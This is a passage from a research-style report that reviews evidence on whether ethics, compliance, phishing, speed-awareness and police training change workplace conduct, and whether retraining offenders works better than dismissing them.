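Few studies track how people behave at work after ethics training. In Insurance Journal's *Teaching Ethics* (2019), Kowaleski says a key barrier has been that it is hard to observe both the training and what people did afterward. His study was the first to use records to show how such training affects conduct in the financial sector, although regulators had required ethics exams there for decades.

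Scientists also take ethics courses, usually called training in the responsible conduct of research, and the evidence that they work is no stronger. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* tried a technique for making scientists more aware of their own lapses. Questionable practices, such as reporting only the analyses that worked, fall short of fraud. The results did not support the main hypothesis, and if anything, the technique seemed to encourage scientists to rationalize what they did. The same paper reports that some earlier studies of research ethics courses found marginal benefits and others found little or none, and that in some cases trainees became overconfident about their ability to handle ethical problems.

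*Modalities for teaching responsible and ethical conduct of research online* describes the effects of ethics training as "modest at best" in most studies, both in science and in companies, but notes that recent reviews suggest programs are improving. It also reports that many published studies leave out essential details of their methods. That makes it hard to tell which kind of course produced better results, or whether newer courses change conduct any more than older ones did.

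### Reminders to be honest

Reminding people of their morals just before they have a chance to cheat may not reduce cheating, though it is much cheaper than a course. For some years psychologists seemed to have evidence that it worked, but researchers who repeated two of the best-known experiments with far more people did not find the effect.

In a 2008 experiment by Mazar, Amir and Ariely, 229 participants wrote down either as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember or ten books they had read in high school. They then had four minutes to search a series of grids for pairs of numbers that added up to ten. Two participants, chosen at random, would receive $10 for every grid they reported solving. Half of the participants tore out and kept their worksheets, so nobody could check their claims. In this group, people who had recalled books claimed to have solved 4.22 grids on average,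 compared with 2.77 for those who had recalled the commandments. Participants who had to hand in their worksheets solved about three, whichever list they had written, so recalling the commandments appeared to have eliminated cheating.

Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories with 5,786 participants. They published their plan in advance, and the original researchers approved it. The main analysis covered 4,674 participants from 19 of the laboratories. Those who had a chance to cheat claimed 0.11 more grids after recalling the commandments than after recalling books, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more. Any reduction in cheating from the reminder is therefore probably less than a tenth of a grid, compared with 1.45 in the original. By then, the 2008 paper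 had received more than 1,600 citations and contributed to policy recommendations for President Obama.

The other experiments tested whether the placement of a signature affects honesty. People usually sign tax and insurance forms after filling them in. In 2012, Shu and colleagues reported that people were more honest if they signed a declaration of truthfulness at the top, before entering any figures. The evidence came from two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, and a field experiment with 13,488 customers of a car insurer.

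Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, ran six new studies with 5,794 participants in total and found no such effect. All five researchers from the 2012 paper joined the last study, which repeated that paper's first experiment with 1,235 people. Participants solved number puzzles, then reported their earnings and travel expenses on a tax form and were paid based on what they reported. Signing at the beginning rather than the end did not detectably change how many people cheated, how much they overstated their earnings or what they claimed in expenses. Cheating was common enough to leave room for a reduction, since 56% of those who signed at the end cheated.

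Kristal and colleagues also noticed that in the old field experiment, the cars in one group had already traveled about 15,000 miles more on average than those in the other before any customer signed the new form. Random assignment almost never produces so large a gap between groups of that size. Data Colada, a blog where behavioral scientists check published research, later presented evidence that the experiment's data were fraudulent. The journal issued a retraction notice in September 2021, according to a note by Nina Mazar, one of the researchers, on Many Co-Authors' *Living #100*.

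These failures give employers good reason to doubt that a brief moral prompt, such as a line at the top of an expense form, will make staff more honest. Some pledges and honor codes may still work. Kristal and colleagues compared signing first with signing last, and they say they did not settle whether honor codes or oaths work in general. Several laboratory studies have found less cheating among people who made a pledge than among people who made none. The failures also don't count against the securities exam, since preparing for a professional exam is very different from spending two minutes recalling a list.

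### How companies judge their own training

Many companies don't know whether their compliance training prevents misconduct, because they measure how many employees complete it instead. *Why Compliance Programs Fail—and How to Fix Them* (Chen and Soltes, 2018) cites a survey by the consulting firm Deloitte and the trade publication Compliance Week, which suggests that completion rates are the most common measure of this training, which teaches staff the laws and company rules they must follow. A company might call a course effective because 90% or 95% of employees finished it. Only 70% of companies tried to measure the effectiveness of their compliance programs, and a third of those were confident that they were using the right measures.

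From 2015 to 2017, Hui Chen advised the US Justice Department on whether companies under investigation had effective compliance programs. Eugene Soltes studies corporate misconduct at Harvard Business School. Both object to the usual measures of whether such programs work.

| What companies count | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Employees who finished a course | People can finish without learning anything or using what they learned |
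| Quiz scores | Employees may have known the answers beforehand, so the company also needs a test before the course |
| Signed copies of the code of conduct | A signature may give legal grounds to fire someone, but people sign documents they haven't read |
| Employees disciplined | Five punishments could mean that five people broke the rules or that 50 did and 45 escaped |
| Calls to a whistleblower hotline | More calls could mean more wrongdoing or more trust in the hotline |
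| Answers to staff surveys | People who have broken the rules may be less willing to take part |

An attendance record is poor evidence that an employee listened to compliance training, as the case of Garth Peterson, an employee of the bank Morgan Stanley, shows. When the Justice Department charged him in 2012, it noted that he had attended seven compliance sessions and received 35 reminders about the kind of conduct at issue, which Chen and Soltes describe as bribing a government official. The department did not prosecute Morgan Stanley, and observers took that as approval of its program. Peterson complained that the training "wasn't getting into people's heads". He said that an employee could join a training call, give his name, then put the phone down and go back to work. Peterson had an obvious interest in blaming the program, but his description shows how an employee could be recorded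 as attending without listening.

Chen noticed that companies under investigation routinely reported how often they had trained the wrongdoers on the subject of their misconduct. The companies meant this as a defense, but it is also evidence that the training failed with those people. It is weak evidence about the training as a whole, because it leaves out everyone who took the same course and might have broken the rules without it.

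Chen and Soltes want companies to test employees before and after training, and then study whether trained employees break fewer rules. They recommend regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. This would be much better than counting how many employees finish a course, but regression can adjust only for what a company has recorded, which may not include managers' reasons for sending someone on a course. A company that plans to train everyone could avoid this problem by training departments in random order, as the New York police did. Data security is unusually easy to study this way, because an employer can send staff a fake phishing email (one that tries to trick them into giving up a password) and count how many are fooled.

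Organizations still too often judge training only by how many people finish it or pass the quiz, according to an article from the Society of Corporate Compliance and Ethics (2025), a professional association.

### What US prosecutors ask

American companies have had a financial reason to run compliance programs since 1991, when the US Sentencing Commission offered much lower fines to those with an "effective compliance program". Prosecutors then had to distinguish effective programs from ones that existed only on paper. To help them, Chen drafted a list of questions, which the Justice Department published in 2017 as *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*. *Key Updates to the DOJs Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (Good, Dunn and Wykowska, 2024) explains the department's September 2024 update.

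Under the U.S. Department of Justice's 2024 guidance, prosecutors start by asking whether a company's compliance program is well designed, whether the company applies it in good faith with enough resources and authority, and whether it works in practice. The department has no fixed formula for judging the answers and considers the company's size, industry and other circumstances. The 2017 version included more specific questions about training, such as how the company decided who needed it and how it measured the results. Another question was whether the company had ever fired or otherwise disciplined anyone for the type of misconduct under investigation.

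Prosecutors consider the program as it stood at the time of the offense and again when they decide whether to bring charges. A company can therefore improve its position after it is caught, and new training is a quick way to show that it has responded. But under its 2026 enforcement policy, the Justice Department still expects companies to also find and address the root causes of misconduct and to discipline employees, according to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*. If salespeople cheated because they could not meet their targets honestly, a course on honesty would not fix that.

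Soltes saw companies treat the Justice Department's 2017 list of questions as a manual. They assumed that having an answer to every question would satisfy the department, and they picked data that made their programs look effective. Prosecutors therefore have to judge whether a company has measured conduct or only collected favorable figures.

They will soon have to make such judgments about AI companies too. On December 3, 2026, the Department of Justice announced guidance for evaluating compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI (*Department of Justice Super Intelligence Task Force Issues Guidance for Corporate Compliance*).

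## What happens to people who are caught: retraining, punishment or dismissal?

Employers give most of the courses described so far to everyone. Retraining people who have already failed is the closest human case to patching a model, but an employer can also punish or dismiss them. The best experiments on such retraining come from data security, where an employer can retrain staff who fall for a fake phishing email, then send them another and see whether they do better.

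### Hospital staff who clicked on a fake email

Security firms sell embedded training, in which an employee who clicks the link in a fake phishing email immediately sees a web page that explains the mistake and how to avoid repeating it. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested this training on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical center in California. The center sent each employee about one fake email a month for eight months in 2023.

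Before the first email, the center randomly divided its staff into five groups of about 3,950. In the control group, people who clicked saw only an error message. In two other groups they saw a page of tips, and in the remaining two an interactive exercise with questions. Each format had a generic version and a version about the email that had just fooled the person.

The odds of clicking were about 9.5% lower in the training groups than in the control group (95% confidence interval, 5% to 14%). The click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower on average. The email's content mattered far more. About 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, and 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. An employer without a control group could easily send a hard-to-spot email first and an obvious one later, then credit the training with the improvement.

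The 1.7-point gap probably understates the training's effect on people who received it, because the training groups included people who had not yet clicked on anything and so had seen no training. Fewer than 10% of employees clicked in the first month, and the share who had clicked at least once did not reach 56% until the eighth. The effect on people who had seen a training page may therefore have been two or three times as large, which would still be small compared with a 31% click rate.

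Few people studied the pages. The table shows what happened in the 15,332 training sessions.

| Training format | Closed immediately | Median time on page | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic tips | 40% | 7 seconds | 33% |
| Generic interactive exercise | 51% | 0 seconds | 16% |
| Tips about the email | 37% | 10 seconds | 24% |
| Interactive exercise about the email | 44% | 6 seconds | 24% |

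Boredom with repeated training doesn't explain this, because people completed their first session no more often than later ones.

None of the four formats consistently beat the others across the ten emails. They differed only among people who finished the training. People who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than people who received one but didn't finish it. But each additional page of tips a person completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking.

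These last results don't come from random assignment, since employees chose whether to finish. Careful people may both complete exercises and avoid suspicious links. Ho and colleagues reply that careful people would also have finished the tips, and finishing the tips didn't predict better behavior. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because completing an exercise required answering every question, while finishing the tips required only clicking a button at the bottom of the page. Those who completed exercises may therefore have been a more careful group.

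The medical center also required a yearly online security course, which covered phishing. Employees who had taken it in the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue for it.

### When the training page made things worse

An earlier and longer experiment found that embedded training did harm. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) worked with a company of more than 56,000 people in logistics, finance, transport and IT. Over 15 months, the company sent eight fake emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees. Half of them saw a training page after a mistake, and the other half saw nothing. In the training half, 801 people clicked on two or more of the emails, compared with 647 in the other half. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

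The researchers used a questionnaire to look for a reason. Among respondents who remembered the training page, 43% agreed that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the page had protected them from a real attack. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so this explanation is tentative. Reading the page was also voluntary, and Lain and colleagues point out that they did not test compulsory training.

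The same experiment tested a warning above suspicious emails. Employees who got no warnings clicked 3,964 times, while an equally large group that saw a short warning clicked 1,427 times, almost two-thirds fewer. A longer warning that listed the reasons for suspicion did not work significantly better. Warning employees as they decided whether to click therefore helped the company much more than teaching them after a mistake.

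A follow-up experiment suggests that training, where it helps, also works mainly as an alert. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, found that the benefit came from the periodic reminder that phishing exists, and that employees rarely read the material. They concluded that phishing exploits inattention rather than ignorance, even among the most susceptible employees, and that forcing people to take the training does not help. According to Ho and colleagues, employees at the company who received only an email warning of consequences for future failures did as well as those who received training.

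Ho and colleagues also describe a study by Gordon and others of a US healthcare system that required employees to take an intensive course if they had failed at least five phishing tests in two years. In the next five tests, these employees still clicked more often than their colleagues. The course may still have helped somewhat, but to find out, the researchers would have needed a group of equally frequent clickers who did not take it.

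All of these studies concern carelessness. An employee who clicks on a phishing link gains nothing by it and would rather not have done it, unlike someone who cheats customers or bullies a colleague.

### Speeding drivers: a class or a fine

Speeding is a better test because drivers usually choose to do it. In most of England and Wales, the police can offer drivers caught slightly over the limit a four-hour class instead of a fine and three penalty points. A driver who reaches twelve points can lose their license. The class is mostly group discussion and exercises about why people speed and how they could stop. By 2017, nearly 1.2 million people a year were taking it.

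*Impact Evaluation of the National Speed Awareness Course* (Barrett, 2018) reports a study by the research firm Ipsos MORI and the University of Leeds for the UK Department for Transport. The study used records from 13 English police forces on 2.2 million drivers caught speeding between 2012 and 2017, of whom 1.4 million took the course. Police caught 21% of course participants speeding again within three years, compared with 23% of drivers who were offered the course but received a fine and points instead.

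Drivers who turned down the course were more likely than those who accepted it to have an earlier motoring conviction (2.7% against 1.6%), and the two groups may also have differed in unrecorded ways. Barrett's team therefore estimated the course's effect in four ways, each of which deals with selection bias differently.

| Comparison with course participants | Fall in reoffending after 6 months | After 3 years |
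|---|---|---|
| All who did not take up the offer, with adjustments for driving record, speed, experience and other factors | 23% | 9% |
| Those who did not take up the offer but most resembled participants | 20% | 5.5% |
| Drivers caught just too fast to qualify for an offer | About 12% | About 13% |
| Drivers who live farther from a course, and so are less likely to attend | 21% | 7% |

The third comparison is the most convincing. National guidelines recommended offering the course to drivers going no more than 10% plus 9 miles per hour over the limit, which is 42 in a 30 zone. Drivers caught at 42 and 43 probably have similar attitudes to speeding, but usually only those caught at 42 get the offer. Researchers call this a regression discontinuity design, and near the threshold it comes close to a randomized experiment, but it covers only the fastest of the eligible drivers. The comparison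 by distance is less reliable, because people who live far from a course tend to live in rural areas and may drive differently anyway.

The course did better under all four methods, so it very probably reduced repeat offenses more than the fine and points did. The effect is modest. After three years, about 21 in 100 participants had reoffended, compared with about 23 who would have done so otherwise, a reduction of 10%.

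Some of the course's success might come from deterrence rather than from what it taught. Drivers who have taken it can't take it again for three years, so they know that another offense in that time will bring a fine and points. Drivers who accepted points the first time may still be offered a course for their next offense, and about 27,000 of them took one after a later offense. But the points were also a deterrent, because they brought drivers closer to losing their licenses, and the study found that drivers offended less as they approached that threshold.

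The records also include only drivers who were caught, so someone who learned to slow down only near cameras would look reformed. Counting collisions avoids this problem, but the data contained only 401 that caused injury, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

Even so, the records are much more informative than drivers' own reports. In a 2011 evaluation of the same course, only 31% of participants answered a follow-up survey, and 99% of those who did said they had changed how they drove.

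### Advisers who are dismissed and hired elsewhere

Dismissal often settles the matter for the employer more firmly than retraining does, but the person dismissed may go on to work for a competitor. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) found that 7% of US financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and about a third of those were repeat offenders. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but other firms hired many of them, which partly undid the discipline. Some firms persistently engage in misconduct and survive alongside firms with clean records.

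The one-third figure is not quite a forecast of how many offenders will reoffend, because some advisers with a single offense had committed it recently and had little time to commit another, while others had left the business and could no longer offend in it. We also can't tell from the figure what, if anything, employers did to correct the advisers they kept.

Firms have a commercial reason to overlook an adviser's record. *Misconduct and market implications* (2026) explains that a significant share of the money an adviser manages follows that adviser to a new firm. A firm that dismisses an adviser therefore risks losing clients to the next firm that hires the adviser.

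Mergers give some idea of what a firm gains when offenders leave. *Misconduct Synergies* (Tookes and Yimfor, 2025) found that new reports of employee misconduct fell by 17% to 22% after investment advisory firms merged. Another version of the paper gives 28% to 37%, so the size of the fall depends on the analysis. Part of the fall came from the departure of employees with high misconduct at the acquired firms. Many of them stayed in the industry, so some of the misconduct probably moved with them. Mergers also bring new managers and new controls, so we can't credit the whole fall to these departures.

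### Fired police officers who return to policing

Some police agencies also hire officers whom other agencies have fired. Grunwald and Rappaport (2020) call them "wandering officers" in *The Wandering Officer*, which covers some 98,000 full-time officers at about 500 Florida agencies over 30 years. Grunwald said in an interview that about 1,100 wandering officers were at work in the state in any given year, roughly 3% of all full-time officers (Good Authority, *What happens when a police officer gets fired?*, 2020). Fired officers who found another police job tended to do so within three years, and to move to smaller agencies with less money.

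Florida police officers who had been fired and then hired by another employer were fired again about twice as often as other officers were fired. They were also more likely to receive a complaint for what the state calls a "moral character violation". Both differences appeared whether they were compared with rookies or with experienced officers who had never been fired.

This suggests that being fired once did not reform most of these officers, or at least did not bring them up to the standard of their colleagues. Another possible explanation is that a police chief who knows about an officer's past may watch that officer more closely and be less patient with a second lapse. Grunwald and Rappaport could not determine exactly why agencies had fired people, so some first dismissals might have been for brutality and others for poor performance. They also compared fired officers with officers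 who had not been fired, rather than with officers who had done something similar and kept their jobs. The study therefore gives agencies a good reason to be wary of hiring wandering officers, but does not show whether the first agency should have retrained those officers.

### What a toxic worker costs

Employers who favor dismissal sometimes cite *Toxic Workers* (Housman and Minor, 2015), which calculated that avoiding one toxic worker saved a firm about $12,500 in turnover costs, while hiring a star, someone in the top 1% for productivity, was worth about $5,300. The study used data on more than 50,000 workers at 11 firms and counted workers as toxic if their employer had fired them for behavior such as sexual harassment, violence, fraud or a serious breach of policy. About one worker in 20 met that description, according to *Toxic employee or superstar*, dvm360's account of the study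 for veterinary practices.

The calculation applies more directly to hiring than to firing. By the time a firm dismisses a toxic worker, it has already paid part of the cost it would have avoided by not hiring them, and it has to find a replacement. Housman and Minor put the same value on turning a toxic worker into an average one as on avoiding that worker, so retraining would be worth just as much if it worked. But the comparison with star employees doesn't show whether any method of retraining can make a toxic worker average.

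Defining toxic workers by their dismissal also hides the people who would be most useful for answering that question. An employee who behaved badly but improved after a warning does not count as toxic in these data, and neither does one whose employer tolerated the behavior for years.

Housman and Minor concluded that toxic workers are a product of both the characteristics they bring with them and the environment they work in. To the extent that the environment is responsible, a firm that replaces the worker and changes nothing else may soon have another toxic worker.

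### Misconduct spreads between coworkers

Coworkers are part of that environment. Stratton Oakmont was an American brokerage firm notorious for fraud, and regulators expelled it from the industry. Many of its advisers moved to other firms. Shortly afterward, their new coworkers began committing similar frauds, according to a 2015 draft of *Is Fraud Contagious?* by Dimmock, Gerken and Graham.

Another possible explanation is that dishonest firms prefer to hire dishonest people, in which case the people who work with them would have cheated anyway. To separate the two explanations, Dimmock, Gerken and Graham's *Is Fraud Contagious?* (2018) looked at mergers between advisory firms, because advisers don't usually choose whom their employer merges with. After a merger, some branches of a firm gained coworkers with a history of misconduct and others did not. Comparing branches of the same firm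 removes any effect the merger had on the firm as a whole. Advisers were more likely to commit misconduct if their new coworkers had a history of it.

Good behavior doesn't seem to spread as easily as bad behavior. In an article for the American Association for Physician Leadership, the researchers write that honest employees rarely prompt dishonest ones to make better choices. Placing an offender in a well-behaved team may therefore not reform them.

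The finding adds a drawback to both retraining and dismissal. If an employer retrains an offender, colleagues remain exposed to the offender while the training takes effect, and for longer if it fails. The phishing and speeding studies would not detect this harm, because they measure only the trained person's behavior. If the employer dismisses the offender and a competitor hires them, the competitor's staff are exposed instead.

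### Comparing retraining with removal

None of these studies experimentally compared retraining offenders with dismissing them, and an employer could hardly choose whom to dismiss at random. Existing records are a poor substitute because employers tend to dismiss people for the worst offenses and retrain them for milder ones, so the two groups differ from the start.

Studies of retraining follow the individual, while most research on removal follows the firm or the whole occupation. To see why this matters, suppose a company catches 100 employees cheating customers, 33 of whom will do it again if nothing changes. A course that reduces repeat offenses by 10%, roughly what the speeding course achieved over three years, leaves 30 who cheat again. If the company dismisses all 100, none of them will cheat its customers again, but a few of their replacements might, and the company loses 67 people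 who would not have reoffended.

Now suppose that competitors hire half of the dismissed employees, and that those hired are as likely to cheat again as the rest. About 16 of them will cheat at their new firms. Dismissal still prevents more cheating than the course does, provided that few of the replacements cheat, but customers across all firms gain only about half of what the company's own records would show. Customers gain even less if the dismissed employees' new colleagues start cheating too.

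With an effect of 10%, retraining alone is a weak way to protect customers from people who are likely to offend again. It looks better when few offenders would repeat the offense anyway, or when each repeat does little damage, as with most drivers caught a few miles per hour over the limit. A stronger course might change this conclusion, but the studies of people already caught have not found one with a large and lasting effect.

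Researchers could use a method like the speeding evaluation's to compare retraining with dismissal directly, without assigning people at random. Some employers dismiss people at a fixed threshold, such as a certain number of disciplinary points. Researchers could compare employees just below the threshold, who kept their jobs and went on a course, with those just above it, who were dismissed. They would have to follow the dismissed employees into their next jobs, which is possible for financial advisers and Florida's police because their records cover multiple employers, but most occupations have no such records.

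## Why does training often change words more than conduct, and what makes it go further?

Most of the courses described so far improved what people knew or said but had little effect on what they did. Researchers commonly offer four explanations. People may resent the pressure and resist the message. Employers may hold courses mainly to satisfy courts or the public. Trainees may not think of what they learned when they need it. Or they may return to a workplace where managers and incentives still favor the old behavior. All four could be true at once, but each calls for a different remedy.

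### Do people resent the pressure?

The best-known evidence for resentment comes from Legault, Gutsell and Inzlicht (2011), in *Ironic Effects of Antiprejudice Messages*. They divided 103 non-Black students at the University of Toronto Scarborough into three groups. One group read a brochure that urged them to combat prejudice and comply with social norms, and another read a brochure that explained why reducing prejudice was worthwhile and emphasized that the choice was theirs. The third read only a definition of prejudice. All then answered a questionnaire about attitudes toward Black people. Compared with students who read the definition, those who read the brochure urging compliance scored as more prejudiced, and those who read the brochure emphasizing choice scored as less prejudiced. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, in which 109 students wrote a few sentences about either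 the obligation to be unprejudiced or the satisfaction of being unprejudiced.

These experiments were small, with about 35 students in each group, and they measured attitudes rather than how students treated anyone. *A global experiment on motivating social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) tested the same idea on 25,718 people in 89 countries in 2020. They read a forceful, shaming message about social distancing, a message that gave reasons and respected their choice, or no message. Those who read the forceful message felt no more defiant than those who read no message. Those who read the respectful message felt slightly less defiant, but neither message changed people's intentions to keep their distance. Participants had already heard a lot about social distancing, so one more message may have made little difference. Still, the result suggests that a controlling tone doesn't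 reliably backfire.

The workplace evidence on mandatory training is also mixed. Dobbin and Kalev's panel showed worse results after mandatory diversity courses than after voluntary ones, but New York's mandatory police course produced no visible backlash. *The impact of diversity training on workplace behavior*, a meta-analysis of 12 studies, found an average improvement of 0.25 standard deviations after voluntary courses and 0.09 after mandatory ones. Only three of the courses were known to be mandatory, and a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

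### Is the course only for show?

The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that employers often respond to vague discrimination laws with symbolic compliance. They set up policies, offices and courses that show attention to the law, whether or not these change how the employer treats people. Judges may then accept these policies and courses as evidence of fair treatment.

Kaiser and colleagues (2013), in *Presumed Fair*, tested how diversity programs, such as training, affect the way people judge a company. In six experiments, White people and men thought companies with programs were fairer than companies without them, even when there was clear evidence that the companies had treated minorities or women unfairly. They also reacted more harshly to people who complained of discrimination at companies with programs.

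An employer can therefore benefit from a course that doesn't change conduct. This helps explain why ineffective courses survive, but not why they are ineffective, since a course bought for show might still work. The employer's motive probably matters indirectly, because an employer that mainly wants an attendance list has little reason to pay for practice time.

### Does the learning stay in the classroom?

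Research on the transfer of training examines whether people apply what they learn on a course to their work. Earlier meta-analyses of diversity training found that it improved learning by about 0.4 standard deviations. *The impact of diversity training on workplace behavior* included only studies that measured behavior at work, between three weeks and a year after the course, and found that behavior improved by an average of 0.29 standard deviations.

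Even that figure depends on how the researchers measured behavior. In the nine studies that relied entirely on trainees' reports of their own behavior, the average improvement was 0.40. In the two that relied on other evidence, it was −0.04, or about zero. One of these was Chang and colleagues' experiment with the global company. In the other, coworkers of county government managers reported, a year after a course, how the managers treated people from other cultures. Two studies can't establish that diversity training never changes behavior, but we would expect this contrast if trainees overstated how much they had changed.

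Courses in which trainees planned how they would apply the material had an average effect of 0.44, compared with 0.10 for other courses. This seems to support the transfer explanation, because a plan connects a lesson to a situation where the trainee will need it. However, the only two studies that used stricter measures than self-reports were of courses without planning, so planning may look more useful than it is.

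The phishing experiments fit the transfer explanation better, since employees seemed to benefit from a periodic reminder that phishing exists rather than from the training material. But those employees were inattentive, so the explanation may not apply to a manager who deliberately favors friends for promotion and may remember the course well.

### Is everything else at work the same as before?

Salespeople who take a course on honest selling still earn the same commission, and employees who take a course on respect may still have a boss who laughs at disrespectful jokes. *Developing & Delivering Effective Anti-Bias Training* (2020) suggests that studies of diversity training may disagree partly because support from leaders differs. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it.

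A police experiment by Owens and colleagues (2018) comes closer to testing it, because supervisors did the training. They asked officers to reflect on how they had made recent decisions, and during the conversation they modeled the respectful treatment they wanted officers to show the public. *A Cognitive View of Policing* (Dube, MacArthur and Shah, 2023) reports that officers who had these conversations were less likely to make arrests six weeks later. The result suggests that supervisors can help change conduct. To show that the supervisors' involvement made the difference, the researchers would also have needed a group that had the same conversations with an outsider.

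### A short video before choosing candidates

Arslan, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviorally designed training leads to more diverse hiring*, tried to address several of these problems at once. They worked with a telecommunications and engineering company of roughly 100,000 employees that wanted to hire more women and more people from abroad. The company randomly assigned all of its roughly 7,500 managers to one of two training groups or a control group. Managers in the training groups received an email from senior executives with a link to a seven-minute video when they were about to choose which applicants to interview. The control group received no email.

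In the diversity video, two executives told managers to judge applicants on their skills, to consider which perspectives were missing from their team, and to try to bring in someone from an underrepresented background. The other video gave similar advice but presented it as a way to build a more effective team, without mentioning diversity. Watching was voluntary, and keen managers might have been more likely to watch, so the researchers counted the decisions of every manager with a vacancy, including those who ignored the email.

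The main analysis covered 10,433 job openings from 3,385 managers in the second half of 2022. The table compares managers sent the diversity video with those sent nothing. The percentage points refer to the share of openings for which a manager shortlisted at least one such applicant, or hired one.

| Applicants | Shortlisted | Hired |
|---|---|---|
| Women | +3.0 points (12% more likely) | No clear change |
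| People from another country | +2.7 points (13%) | +2.1 points (20%) |
| Women from another country | +2.1 points (28%) | +1.2 points (41%) |

These are changes in real decisions, not in survey answers. Iris Bohnet, one of the researchers, said that as far as the team knew, this was the first field experiment in a company to show that diversity training can affect hiring, according to Harvard Kennedy School, where she teaches.

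The evidence for the increase in foreign hires is weaker than it looks in the table. Arslan and colleagues had planned in advance to study women and, if they could get the data, racial and ethnic minorities. The company could supply only nationality, so they added the nationality analyses later. When researchers choose an outcome after an experiment has begun, they have more chances to find an effect by luck. The increase in hiring of women, which they had planned to study, was not statistically significant. Ericsson, which appears to be the unnamed company, nevertheless reports "a 13% increase in women hires" in *What does it take to increase the diversity of our hires*.

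The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept and say they can't tell which part of the training worked. The diversity video was timely, concerned a specific decision, came from senior people and made the company's wishes plain. Managers may have learned from it or simply done what an executive asked. The team-effectiveness video had no significant effect, but in most comparisons its results did not differ significantly from the diversity video's. Effects were larger in the company's home country, where managers may have felt closer to the executives.

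Timing may matter less than the researchers expected. Managers who hired for several jobs received the email only for the first, yet the researchers detected no difference between its effect on that job and on later ones. If the video had worked only by reminding managers at the right moment, its effect should have faded. Arslan and colleagues suggest that managers may have gained a better opinion of the applicants they interviewed, or learned that senior management cared about diversity.

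### Chicago police in the simulator

The hiring video encouraged managers to do something their employer wanted. Dube and colleagues tried to reduce harmful conduct by Chicago police officers, which is closer to the purpose of corrective training. They reasoned that officers under stress sometimes use force or make needless arrests because they settle too quickly on one interpretation of a situation. For example, an officer might assume that a teenager who runs away is guilty of something, when the teenager is only scared.

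The researchers' course, Situational Decision-making, took 16 hours, split into four sessions usually several weeks apart. It taught officers to notice common errors, such as assuming the worst or taking someone's behavior as a personal insult. Officers then practiced in about 12 simulator exercises, speaking to life-sized people on a screen while a trainer controlled the replies. After each exercise, trainers asked officers what they had thought was happening, what evidence they had for it and what else might have explained it. Officers also used the method on patrol between sessions and discussed how it had gone.

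Of 2,070 officers, the researchers randomly assigned 1,059 to the course. The others took different police courses to complete their required training hours, so the experiment compared this course with ordinary training rather than with none. In the four months after the course, the department's records showed these differences:

- Trained officers used non-lethal force 23% less often. Per 1,000 officers, the comparison group used it about 38 times a month and the trained group about 29 times.
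- They made 23% fewer discretionary arrests, a category the researchers had defined in advance. It covers charges such as disorderly conduct and disobeying an officer, which often arise when an officer is irritated.
- They arrested 11% fewer Black people, with no detectable change in arrests of other people.

The course said little about race, so the last result contrasts strikingly with the null result of New York's course on implicit bias.

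Trained officers' overall activity, including traffic stops and gun recoveries, did not fall, so they probably did not achieve these results by avoiding difficult situations. They might have reported force less often, since police file those reports themselves. But arrests are harder to hide, and trained officers also took about half as many days off for injuries on duty. The researchers had not planned the injury analysis in advance, but it suggests that officers' conduct on the street had changed.

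The effects seem to have weakened after the first four months. Over the full year, use of force fell by 12% and discretionary arrests by 18%. The estimates for the later months are too imprecise to show when the benefit faded, but Dube and colleagues expect officers would need refresher courses.

The Chicago result also limits two of the four explanations. The department ordered the assigned officers to attend, so a compulsory course can work, and 83% of officers who filled in an evaluation said they liked this one. Training can also work without changing officers' incentives, which the experiment left as they were, although this may help explain why the effects weakened.

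### Respectful policing in high-crime streets

*Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022) tested a longer course on a much smaller group. Procedural justice means treating people fairly and with respect, which includes hearing their side, deciding without favoritism and explaining the decision. The researchers matched 28 officers in pairs and randomly chose one from each pair for the training. They then selected 120 high-crime street segments in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston, and randomly assigned half of them to the trained officers.

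Those 14 officers took a five-day course that included scenario discussions and role play, then a one-hour refresher about three months later. The others had half a day of training on policing high-crime streets. Both groups then patrolled their assigned streets for nine months.

Observers who did not know which officers had taken the course rode along on 129 shifts and recorded 508 interactions with the public. Trained officers were more likely to listen, and they were more neutral and respectful. They made over 60% fewer arrests than the comparison group. Residents of the streets they patrolled became less likely than other residents to say that the police harassed people or used too much force, but their trust in the police's authority did not measurably change.

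Officers had agreed to the ride-alongs, so those who had taken the course knew they were being watched and knew what good behavior would look like. The observations alone could therefore reflect a surface change. The arrest records and the residents' answers make that less likely, because they cover the long periods when no observer was in the car.

Reported crime was 14% lower in the trained officers' streets than in the comparison streets, which suggests that officers were not making fewer arrests by ignoring serious crime. The drop in arrests might itself explain part of that difference, since an arrest usually produces a crime report. Weisburd and colleagues reply that reported crime fell more than average in Cambridge, where officers made few arrests anyway. Calls from the public about crime did not fall significantly, so the evidence that the training reduced crime is weaker than the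 evidence that it changed officers' behavior.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of the course from that of the officers' orders, because the researchers encouraged trained officers to build trust as well as reduce crime, and told the others to focus only on crime. Only 14 officers were trained, so a few unusually courteous ones could have influenced the results.

### Practice and lectures in safety training

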